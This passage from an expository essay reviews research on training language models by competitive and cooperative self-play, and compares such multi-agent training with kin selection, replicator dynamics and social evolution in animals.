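The two roles are not equally easy. Suppose the player who moves first at noughts and crosses wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%. Its average reward is 0.4, and its opponent's is −0.4. If the program compares every result with zero, a draw counts as neutral for both, although it is a poor result for the first player and a good one for the second. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline b for each role in each game and updates it after every result R:

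b ← 0.95b + 0.05R.

The model learns from R − b. With the baselines at 0.4 and −0.4, a draw now counts as −0.4 for the first player and 0.4 for the second.

Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within roughly 200 training steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The baselines remove much of this noise, as the critic did in hide-and-seek.

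The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), six of them in mathematics. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
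| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation on every model. The three "base" models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or answer questions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two already had this training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Llama had plenty of room to improve, so a high starting score cannot explain its small gain.

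Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on tests of mathematics and science by nine points to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games together. A three-card game seems unlikely to teach enough new reasoning to explain that rise. It could more easily have given the model practice in using methods it already knew.

Liu and colleagues looked for such methods by having another language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is unsurprising because most mathematics problems do not need them. These figures are consistent with transfer but do not show that the games taught the model to analyse cases.

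In an outside rerun with mixed results, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's published code. The model's score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems, fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two questions. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same set. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the model's score rose 18 points in the rerun.

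Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins also reinforces tricks that are useful only in the game, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. They had GPT-4 rate how general the reasoning in each game was and gave more weight to games with higher ratings. Their model reached 60% on AMC-23. The weighting may be a good way to train a model, but it makes the role of competition harder to isolate, because GPT-4 helps decide which reasoning to reinforce.

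### Does the opponent have to learn too?

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. The model improved at first when trained against two existing language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, but then levelled off, with smaller gains than from self-play.

The win rate of the model trained against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, while the self-play model won about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout. Liu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model was exploiting a static opponent, but ordinary improvement would also raise the win rate. A model that wins 62.5% of its games can still learn plenty from the results, because their variance is 94% of its maximum (4p(1 − p) = 0.94, where p is the win rate). Part of self-play's advantage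 may instead come from the start of training, when a model that never beats Gemini learns little from the results.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a fixed opponent makes training too narrow. The model became better at noughts and crosses when it trained against a fixed expert than when it trained by self-play, scoring 88 rather than 75 when it moved first. But it did worse at Connect Four (20 rather than 31) and at a cooperative card game (12 rather than 30). A model that trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in every other game, which suggests that it had stopped producing usable moves rather than just playing badly.

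MARSHAL also trains its model on cooperation. The model plays noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, in which two players exchange hints about their cards and share one score. Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length. After training on all three games, the model averaged 62.8% over seven benchmarks when working alone, up from 60.7%. A model trained by SPIRAL's method averaged 63.8%.

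The advantage of MARSHAL appeared when several copies of a model worked together. In a debate, its model averaged 76.0%, compared with 72.5% for the untrained model and 73.4% for SPIRAL's. In a cooperative team, MARSHAL's model averaged 82.2%, the untrained model 79.1% and SPIRAL's 80.1%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. The evidence for the claim about teamwork is weak, because a model trained only on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, scored 81.5% in the cooperative team, the same as one trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game.

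### Separating the games from the competition

Self-play gives a model an improving opponent, experience with the games, and practice in writing out its reasoning. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating their effects.

Li and colleagues first needed more games. One language model wrote the rules and another turned them into code, within templates that fixed how players receive rewards and hidden information. A model from a different family then wrote its own code from the same rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two programs gave different results. When they deliberately reversed who won, only this comparison caught the error. Of 80 proposed games, 26 entered the collection. Adding SPIRAL's three games and many variations brought the total to 336 versions. Language models, rather than rival agents, therefore did much of the work of inventing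 the training problems.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate how its teacher, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself. In the second, the model played against itself and learned from the results. Only the second stage is an autocurriculum, because the teacher did not learn while it played.

For comparison, other copies of the model were trained to imitate the same teacher either solving ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, or playing only SPIRAL's three games. All were trained on the same amount of text. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks.

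| Model | Before training | Imitating non-game reasoning | Imitating SPIRAL's games | Imitating GameSmith's games | Then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 15.3 points from imitating the teacher's reasoning on ordinary problems. Using games instead added 1.7 points, and self-play added another 2.4, about an eighth of the 19.4-point total gain. Even these 2.4 points may not all come from competition, because the comparison model received no further training.

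Another copy imitated the teacher's moves without the reasoning, and its score fell to 28.8%. The reasoning was evidently the useful part of the teacher's games, although a model that learns to answer without thinking would probably do badly on such tests anyway. About 1,000 games were enough for almost all the benefit of imitation. Variety mattered more than the number of games. With that number held constant, the average score rose from 59.1% with four kinds of game to 63.5% with 23. The breadth of the XLand agents' abilities also depended on the range of games they had played.

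GameSmith's games worked better than the non-game problems for three of the four models, even though the non-game problems came with correct answers that the researchers used to discard the teacher's mistakes. The exception was Mistral, which gained more than twice as much from the non-game problems as from GameSmith's games, and whose score fell slightly when it imitated SPIRAL's games.

The benefit of self-play also depended on how the program calculated its baselines. SPIRAL needs many plays of each game to estimate an average result, but with hundreds of versions, each comes up only a few times. GameSmith combines the average ȳ of the other four recent results for the same version and role with a prediction m from similar games:

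b = (4ȳ + 4m)/8.

If the four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. In the researchers' measurements, the average squared error was about 0.10 for this mixture, 0.24 for the four results alone and 0.13 for the prediction alone. With SPIRAL's baselines instead, self-play on the same games raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base by only 0.2 points and slightly lowered the scores of Mistral and GLM.

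The results seem to conflict with SPIRAL's, where self-play helped more than imitation did. But SPIRAL started self-play from an untrained base model, whereas GameSmith started it after the teacher had already shown the model how to reason through a problem. If imitation and self-play mostly improve the same habits, whichever comes first will produce most of the gain. The small gains of Llama and the DeepSeek model under SPIRAL fit this explanation, as does Qwen3-4B's 2-point gain when working alone under MARSHAL.

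### Does self-play create ability or draw it out?

Liu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that competition develops reasoning. Competition may instead make a model more reliable at using methods it had already learned from human text. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 10% to 60%. The training has probably drawn out an existing ability, because the model would almost certainly have solved the problem at least once in 50 attempts beforehand (the chance of failing every time is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%). If it had failed in thousands of attempts before training, there would be a stronger case that the training created a new ability. The averages from SPIRAL and GameSmith measure how often single attempts succeed, so they cannot show whether the training created an ability or drew out an existing one.

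Training can raise a model's score substantially by drawing out abilities it already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but assigned the rewards at random, so they carried no information about which answers were right. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards went to correct answers.

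Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit on how much each training update can change the model. Suppose an update can raise the probability of a piece of text by at most 20%. If the probability is 0.9, the limit never applies, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. If it is 0.1, it can rise only to 0.12. The limit therefore holds back rare behaviour more than common behaviour. Qwen's common behaviour was working through problems in computer code without running it, and this rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. SPIRAL's settings include the same 20% limit.

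*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that the gains occur because random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence that Qwen had seen many of the test questions: given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Another proposal is that stronger models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

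In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo, an open model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the effect of random rewards depends on a model's stage of training as well as its family. They compared two versions of OLMo, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on selected, more task-focused text. They trained both with the same random rewards on the same answers to newly generated problems that neither could have memorised. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5.

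The best of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That figure exaggerates what random rewards can do, because picking the best run requires the correct answers. But none of the earlier version's runs ended above 9.5% with the same answers and rewards. An even later version trained on questions made of random text, and some runs improved greatly as long as the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The random text contained no problem to solve, so the ability must have come from the model's earlier training.

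This may help explain why Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematical text, gained 8 points from SPIRAL while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2. Liu and colleagues reject the idea that SPIRAL works like random rewards, because training against a random opponent failed. But a random opponent also changes the games. A closer test would keep self-play and choose the winner by coin toss.

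Some gains may be artefacts of scoring. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, standard scoring programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points. Most of this came from models learning to put their answers in the box that the programs read. When Lyu also counted answers stated elsewhere in the text, the gain was 4.0 points. For a larger model with 32 billion parameters and different training, almost none of the gain came from the answer format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that papers on reinforcement learning often underestimate how well a model did before training.

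MARSHAL's scores suggest a similar problem, though Lyu did not test models trained on games. When MARSHAL's model worked alone, most of its gain came from AQUA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, where its score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. Without AQUA, the average gain falls from 2.1 points to 0.4. The untrained model scored 80.7% on AQUA in a debate, so it could evidently solve many of the problems it got wrong alone.

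The evidence suggests that self-play improves these models mainly by drawing out abilities they already have. The gains are largest in models with little practice in answering questions, and training on a teacher's written reasoning produces most of the same gains without competition. SPIRAL's results in games show the same pattern. Its model won 59.5% of games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, up from 18.7% before training, but an ordinary instruction-trained model won 57.6% without self-play.

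An adaptive opponent can still help draw out an ability the model already has, and self-play may also create some new skill. GameSmith's self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's logical reasoning score by 6.5 points after imitation had already raised it by 28.5. To show that the gain from self-play reflected a new ability, researchers would have to find problems that the model could solve after self-play but almost never before, however many attempts it had.

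### Other models and longer training

In self-play, one model can also choose problems for another to solve. Yu, Chen and Tan (2026), in *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit*, reward the first model most when the second succeeds in half its attempts. If the success rate is p, the reward is the smaller of p and 1 − p, minus a penalty for repetition. A separate program generates the problems and checks the answers, so the first model controls only how difficult the problems are.

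The gains varied with the task as well as the model. On questions about an invented set of people and their relationships, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 25.0% to 65.8% and Google's Gemma-2-9B from 11.7% to 40.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0% to 4.2%. On logic puzzles, all three gained between 3 and 6 points. Model families other than Qwen can therefore benefit, though a model that starts with almost no success may have little for self-play to build on.

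Self-play between language models has also shown little sign so far of the continuing escalation that an autocurriculum is supposed to provide. Liu and colleagues report that SPIRAL's gains began to level off with longer training. *SPADE* (2026) reports the same pattern after a few rounds of R-Zero, another method that pairs a problem-setter with a solver. A later method, PasoDoble, kept improving for longer by drawing its problems from a store of existing knowledge, which again suggests that the models need something more than each other to keep improving.

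These experiments used open models with about 4 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. We cannot tell from them whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google use competitive self-play to train their strongest models, or how much it would add. We also cannot infer such training from products in which many agents work together, because a company can put copies of a model into a team without having trained them as a team. In MARSHAL's tests, for example, the original Qwen3-4B scored 87.6% on MATH-500 when working alone and 93.4% in a cooperative team, before any of MARSHAL's multi-agent training.

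## Which features of animal social selection does the training reproduce?

In self-play, an agent trains against opponents that adapt to it. A monkey in a troop also has such opponents, but some are its relatives or old allies, all of them depend on the same food supply, and any of them can die. The table compares these conditions with those in the usual multi-agent training methods and in attempts to make the training more lifelike.

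| Feature | In social animals | In standard training | Attempts to add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting rivals | Rivals evolve and learn | Rivals learn | Already present |
| Lasting relationships with known individuals | Group members know one another, often for years | Each game starts afresh | Agents recognise one another but do not remember past dealings |
| Shifting alliances | Common in some species, such as chimpanzees | Fixed teams | Proposed, not yet demonstrated |
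| Kinship | A matter of degree | A teammate counts fully, an opponent not at all | Rewards weighted by shared genes; simulated families |
| Reproduction and death | Decide which traits spread | A losing agent starts the next game unharmed | Worlds in which agents breed, age and die |
| Scarce food | An animal that finds too little starves | Present only in games about food, usually without starvation | Worlds with limited food and water |
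| Energy cost of a brain | High | None to the agent | Actions cost energy, but a larger network does not |
| Inherited bonding mechanisms | Hormones such as oxytocin support attachment | None | Some agents inherit part of what they find rewarding |

Only adapting rivals are a standard part of the training. They may be enough to produce an arms race, but the social intelligence hypothesis depends on the features in the other rows.

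Ordinary engineering choices explain much of the difference. One network often controls all the agents, sometimes using a number that identifies each agent to learn a different policy for each. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé describe this as common practice. Sharing a network saves computing power, but every agent then learns from what happens to all the others, as if each monkey in a troop learned from every other monkey's falls.

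Teams are usually fixed too. In hide-and-seek, for example, a hider could not change sides, so it never had to win or keep a partner. Male chimpanzees have to maintain their coalitions by grooming, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe, and these coalitions strongly influence which males rank highly and mate.

Agents also don't remember each other between games, so an agent that abandons its partner in one game meets it in the next without a bad reputation. The result still affects the agent's policy, but as a general habit rather than a response to one particular partner. Losing also matters less than it does for animals. A seeker that finds nobody plays again, while a rabbit that loses one chase dies and has no further chance to learn.

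Engineers pay to run a large network, but standard training does not penalize the agent for using a larger one. Such training therefore cannot test Dunbar's proposal that a large brain must provide enough benefit to justify the energy it uses.

Unlike the other missing features, bonding mechanisms make social life easier for an animal. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that bonds reduce the mental effort of managing relationships, and so provided a foundation on which the social brain could evolve. In mammals, touch, calls and eye contact during infancy strengthen these bonds. An agent without such mechanisms has to learn from its rewards alone whom to stay close to.

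### Do learning and natural selection follow the same rules?

Leibo and colleagues defend the comparison with evolution more abstractly. In their 2019 paper, they use "adaptive unit" for anything that evolves or learns, whether a species, a program or a human society, and argue that many of the same principles apply to all of them. They base this partly on a mathematical result about learning in games.

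Biologists describe selection among competing types with the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type becomes more common when it does better than average and rarer when it does worse. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums this up as "grow what is above average".

The learning rule is Cross learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. After an action earns a reward r between 0 and 1, the rule changes that action's probability from p to p + αr(1 − p) and multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − αr, where α sets the step size.

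Suppose an agent chooses action A with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.8, and that A always earns 0.8 and B always earns 0.3. When the agent chooses A, the probability of A rises by 0.64α. When it chooses B, the probability of A falls by 0.06α. The average change is

0.2 × 0.64α − 0.8 × 0.06α = 0.08α.

If 20% of the animals in a population have a fitness of 0.8 and the rest have 0.3, the average fitness is 0.4. According to the replicator equation, the first type's share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.08. Apart from the step size, the two results are the same.

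Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* that as the learning steps become smaller, chance averages out and the agent's action probabilities follow the replicator equation. Two such agents playing each other therefore behave like two populations evolving together. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) simulated learners with a step size of 0.001 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games, and the learners closely followed the paths that the equation predicts. One of the games has no stable solution in which each player sticks to a single action, and there both learners and populations cycle, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

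In Bloembergen and colleagues' table of equivalent terms, a single learning agent corresponds to a whole population, each of its actions to a type of animal, and its reward to fitness. A Go program in training therefore resembles an evolving species more than an animal in a group. Its unsuccessful actions become less likely, just as unsuccessful types of animal become rarer, but nothing in the program corresponds to an individual animal that might need friends or remember enemies.

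### What the equation leaves out

The match between learning and biological selection depends on small steps. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos) compares a model of biological selection with exponential weights, another learning rule that leads to the replicator equation when its steps are tiny. In the biological model, each type's population is multiplied by 1 + δf every generation, where δ is the time between generations. Exponential weights multiplies each action's weight by e^(δf), which is almost equal to 1 + δf when δ is small.

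For example, suppose commuters choose between two roads, and the payoff on each road equals the share of commuters on the other. The stable outcome is an even split. If 60% start on road A, its payoff is 0.4 and road B's is 0.6. With a large step, δ = 20, the biological factors are 9 and 13, and road A's share falls to 51%. The learning factors are e⁸ and e¹², so road B's factor is about 55 times road A's, and road A's share falls to 3%. At the next step almost everyone returns to road A.

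Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that in games of this kind the biological model settles down however large the step is. The learning rule becomes unstable once the step is large enough, and a still larger step makes it chaotic unless the game is evenly balanced like the one above. So learning and selection can behave very differently even in a game with two choices.

Other conditions also apply. Börgers and Sarin found that some versions of their learning model also show "probability matching", which usually means choosing an option about as often as it is rewarded, even when always choosing the best one would bring more reward. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) points out that most of this theory is about games in which each player makes a single choice and the surroundings stay the same. Researchers have since derived similar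 equations for some changing environments, but the original theorem does not cover a game such as hide-and-seek, where a box that the hiders lock now will still be in the seekers' way later.

The equation also starts with a fixed list of types and describes how their shares change, but not where new types come from. According to *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), a Cross learner with two actions stops changing once the probability of one of them reaches 0. Other learning rules keep trying unlikely actions, and Bloembergen and colleagues show that this works like mutation in the equation. Even then, the learner only moves between actions already on the list. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that much less is known about how new behaviour arises than about how learning or selection refines it.

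The equation takes the fitness of each type as given, which matters most for a comparison with animals. The same equation can describe moths competing for nectar and a program choosing between two advertisements, so it cannot show that they face the same pressures. Börgers and Sarin's result gives good reason to expect that a learner can improve, settle into a stable state or cycle as a population does. Whether the learner faces anything like a chimpanzee's social problems depends on the world and rewards its designers provide.

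### When successful groups crowd one another

One way to make that world more lifelike is to let success change the number of competitors. In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that when people became better off, their numbers grew, which made them poorer again. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) turned this into a training method in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*. They were thinking of the spread of humans out of Africa into deserts and the Arctic, which population growth and a changing climate seem to explain better than curiosity does.

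The method distributes several "species" over a set of simulated islands. All members of a species share one network and learn from one another's experience. When a species earns more on one island than on the others, the program sends more of its members there in later games. If μ is the share of the species on an island, φ its average reward there and φ̄ its average over all islands, the island's weight changes in proportion to

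μ(φ − φ̄).

This again follows the principle of the replicator equation, with an added term that keeps some members on the poorer islands. When a policy works well for a few agents, more agents come to use it, and it may then stop working.

The researchers tested this in a game about young clams, which can swim until they settle. A settled clam grows a shell and earns food for the rest of the game, but can never move again. The game lasts 250 steps, so a clam that settles at once earns food for about 249 steps, while one that settles ten steps later earns it for 239. Rich feeding places lie more than ten steps away, beyond what the clam can see at the start. Each extra step of searching means less food unless the clam finds one of these places, so a solitary learner learns to settle immediately. A learner rewarded for curiosity found the rich places only occasionally.

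When there were many clams, settling at once worked badly because clams whose shells touched got no food. The clams learned to swim outwards to avoid one another and eventually came across the rich feeding places. When members of the species then played alone, they still swam to a rich feeding place and settled there, so competition had got them past the local optimum of settling at once.

Clams trained in groups that always had 32 members also found the feeding places, so changes in group size were not essential. But these clams apparently found them less consistently, and they later went back to settling early. Crowding seems to have led to the discovery, and changes in group size made it more reliable.

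A second game tested whether different species could learn to help one another. Agents ate two kinds of shrub, each of which slowed the growth of the other. An agent earned more by eating the same kind repeatedly, because switching reset its reward to the lowest level. Specialists in different shrubs therefore helped each other by clearing away plants that slowed the growth of the other's food. Four species with separate networks earned more than one species with a single network, which had to learn both diets and how each agent should choose between them. Sharing a network can therefore make some kinds of cooperation harder to learn, as well as reducing the variety of agents.

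Malthusian learning adds crowding and a pressure to find new places to live, but the total number of agents is fixed, at 960 in the shrub experiments, so one island can gain members only if others lose them. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues therefore describe it as a model of migration. Its agents have no parents or offspring, and a clam is affected in the same way whichever other clam blocks it.

### Rewards shared with relatives

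Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé added kinship by giving each agent a string of abstract genes. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match. For example, 1111 and 1110 match at three positions out of four, so h = 0.75. Each agent then receives its own reward plus the rewards of the others, weighted by similarity:

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼrⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other agents. Fixed teams with shared rewards are the special case in which h is 1 for a teammate and 0 for everyone else.

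Suppose that cooperating gives the other player a benefit b = 2 and lowers the cooperator's own reward by c = 1. The table shows an agent's total reward for each outcome, including its share of the other player's reward.

| Outcome | Unrelated (h = 0) | h = 0.25 | h = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
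| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At h = 0.25, the agent gains 0.5 by defecting whatever the other player does. At h = 0.75, it gains 0.5 by cooperating whatever the other does, so there is no longer a dilemma. The agent does better by cooperating if hb > c, which here means h must be above 0.5. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Under that rule, a gene for helping others can spread if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the animal it helps.

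To test whether agents would learn this, Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants. Every agent repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma against all the others, knowing which opponent it faced but not that opponent's genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents similar enough for Hamilton's rule to favour it, and to defect against the rest. For example, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the rule favours cooperating with the 21 other agents that share at least four genes. When each agent received only its own reward, they all defected.

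In another test, the agents could not tell their opponents apart but mostly met members of their own community, who had the same genes. They cooperated more when fewer of their contacts were outside the community. Similarly, the young of many animals stay near their birthplace, so an animal that helps its neighbours is often helping relatives, even if it cannot recognise them.

The agents had to learn which opponents to help, but the researchers built concern for relatives into the reward, whereas in animals it had to evolve. Hamilton's rule follows directly from that reward, so the agents' agreement with the rule is mostly a check that the learning works.

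The similarity measure, h, also differs from relatedness in biology, which usually counts only the similarity beyond what two random members of the population would share. If each gene has two equally common variants, strangers match at half of the positions by chance. Their relatedness is zero but h is 0.5, so these agents would cooperate with an average stranger if the benefit were more than twice the cost.

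Degrees of kinship could produce more interesting alliances than fixed teams do. Rosseau and colleagues imagine a type A that shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. If food is so scarce that cooperation benefits only agents that share more than 50% of their genes, B and C are enemies but A is a friend of both. A might try to make peace, since it loses if they destroy each other, or it might help one of them eliminate the other. These are predictions, and even if they come true, the alliances will depend on genes, whereas chimpanzee coalitions can also change without any genetic change.

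The step from these games to an autocurriculum is still a hypothesis. Rosseau and colleagues expect that in a larger world, where agents gather food, fight and reproduce, growing populations would make food scarcer and repeatedly force agents to choose between closer and more distant relatives. Their earlier abstract, *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, proposed the same idea. The experiments so far use only the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks, with no births, deaths or food.

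It is also uncertain whether more kinship would make agents more intelligent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that in social mammals, higher kinship within groups goes with less reciprocity, less coalition-building and smaller brains. Close relatives may have less need to outwit one another. A simulation that rewards agents for helping their families could be more like nature but provide less of the pressure that Humphrey thought had made primates clever.

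### Families that breed and die

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) had already tested kinship rewards in a simulated world with births and deaths. Its agents collect food, attack one another and reproduce when they have stored enough food. At each step, an agent receives a reward of 1 for itself and 1 for every living copy of its genes. When it dies, it receives a final reward based on how many copies will be alive at each step after its death, with later steps counting for less.

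The final reward can make self-sacrifice worthwhile. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, an old agent with three steps left to live values them at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Ten extra steps of life for a young relative with the same genes, starting now, are worth about 6.5. If the old agent's food would keep the relative alive for those ten steps, the old agent gets more reward by giving up its life.

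The training began with five founders, each with a different gene, and went through four eras. The agents first learned to survive and to attack members of other families. They then became good enough at finding food to reproduce, but in the more crowded world they often attacked their own relatives too. In the third era they learned to spare their kin, and the average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let the young kill and eat them, which shortened the average lifespan but allowed a larger population.

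The sequence resembles an autocurriculum, since the agents' success in the second era created the problem they solved in the third. But the program gave each agent information about how closely related its neighbours were, so recognising kin meant learning to use that information. The families also consisted of exact copies, so cooperation was all or nothing, as in a team.

Abrantes and colleagues then built a harder version in which two parents each contributed half of a child's 32 genes, so agents could be related to 33 different degrees. Agents had to approach one another to breed, although an unrelated neighbour might attack. They seem to have solved this by gathering in one part of the map when they were fertile. Because a single network controlled all the agents, though, the genes affected their rewards and not their behaviour. Rosseau and colleagues do not think the results clearly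 establish a new kind of alliance beyond fixed teams.

In the version with five families, Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with a standard evolutionary algorithm, which tries random variations of a network and favours the more successful ones. The evolutionary algorithm produced smaller populations, and its families quickly died out when they shared a world with families trained by the other method. It used only the final score, whereas a learner can use everything that happens during a life. The comparison was somewhat unequal because the algorithm was not designed for opponents that change. The result still suggests that learning can reach behaviour that selection would favour much faster, provided someone supplies the right reward. They say that their reward is "given by God", and so is possible only in a simulation.

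### Selection without a reward

Other researchers have replaced reward with natural selection. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) placed up to 2,500 agents in a world that never restarts. It built on *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), in which agents reproduce whenever they have kept enough energy for long enough, so there are no separate generations. A child gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. The agents do not learn during their lives, so behaviour changes only because some leave more offspring than others.

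A newborn starts with 65 units of energy and uses 1.1 on every step in which it acts. If it acts on every step and doesn't eat, it dies after 59 steps, before it reaches 100 steps and can reproduce. Another agent can feed it 20 units, enough for about 18 more active steps. A parent that does so gains nothing and moves closer to starvation.

Parents nevertheless evolved to feed their young. In some simulations, the researchers made infants get less energy from a plant, fail more often at eating or move more slowly. The more an infant's survival depended on being fed, the more the agents fed others and the more they favoured their own offspring. Hamilton's rule predicts this when b increases and c stays the same. However, the benefit of being fed explained only about 25% of the variation in how much the agents fed others, and 12% of the variation in how strongly they favoured their own young.

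The researchers then changed the conditions to find out how help reached the right infants. When agents could not tell which infants were their own, the link between need and feeding weakened. It weakened considerably more when infants appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. As in the experiment with communities, help reached the right agents in large part because relatives lived near each other.

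This is better evidence for kin selection than the agreement between Rosseau's agents and Hamilton's rule, because nobody rewarded the parents for their children's survival. However, only one part of Hamilton's rule varied. Each child has a single parent and almost the same network as that parent, so relatedness is always close to 1. The experiment did not show whether an agent would help a sibling more than a cousin.

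Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their largest worlds have more than a million squares and over 60,000 agents, each with its own inherited network. The agents weaken with age and need water, energy and a third resource, biomass, from which they build their offspring. An agent can kill another and eat what it was carrying, so predation is possible without a special rule.

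Without any reward, the populations evolved to search for food by sight, to prey on one another and to make long journeys inland for resources. Agents with a compass became much better at these journeys than agents without one. Some behaviours appeared only in sufficiently large worlds, and others appeared more reliably there. A simulation with a few hundred agents may therefore fail to produce a behaviour because it is too small. Standard multi-agent training may have the same problem, since it often involves only a handful of agents at a time.

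Every action in this world uses energy, and resting uses the least. But the researchers fix the size of the network, so mutations cannot change it. They could test Dunbar's idea directly in a simulation by giving agents networks of different sizes and making the larger ones use more energy. They would then check whether larger networks spread only in worlds where agents had to deal with many known companions.

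### Remembering a partner

Agents in these simulated worlds can reproduce and starve, but they cannot remember how a particular neighbour treated them. Bejjani et al. gave their agents no memory to keep the networks simple, though inherited colours could let an agent distinguish one kind of neighbour from another. The agents in Abrantes et al. and Taylor-Davies et al. also act only on what they currently observe. Those in Rosseau et al. can learn a different habit for each opponent, which is closer to a relationship, but they do not remember the opponent's earlier moves, so they cannot repay a favour or forgive an offence.

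Hide-and-seek agents have a memory, but it lasts only one game. A closer model of primate life would combine the two designs, with agents that remember one another and live in the same world long enough to use that memory. It would also have to let them choose their partners. Agents would have a reason to cultivate allies, and to win over each other's allies, only under these conditions.

Bonding requires something inherited that affects what an animal wants. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents inherit the weights that determine their rewards, then learn from those rewards during their lives. Selection could in principle favour a weight that made company rewarding, though this would be a much simpler mechanism than oxytocin, which strengthens attachment to particular individuals.

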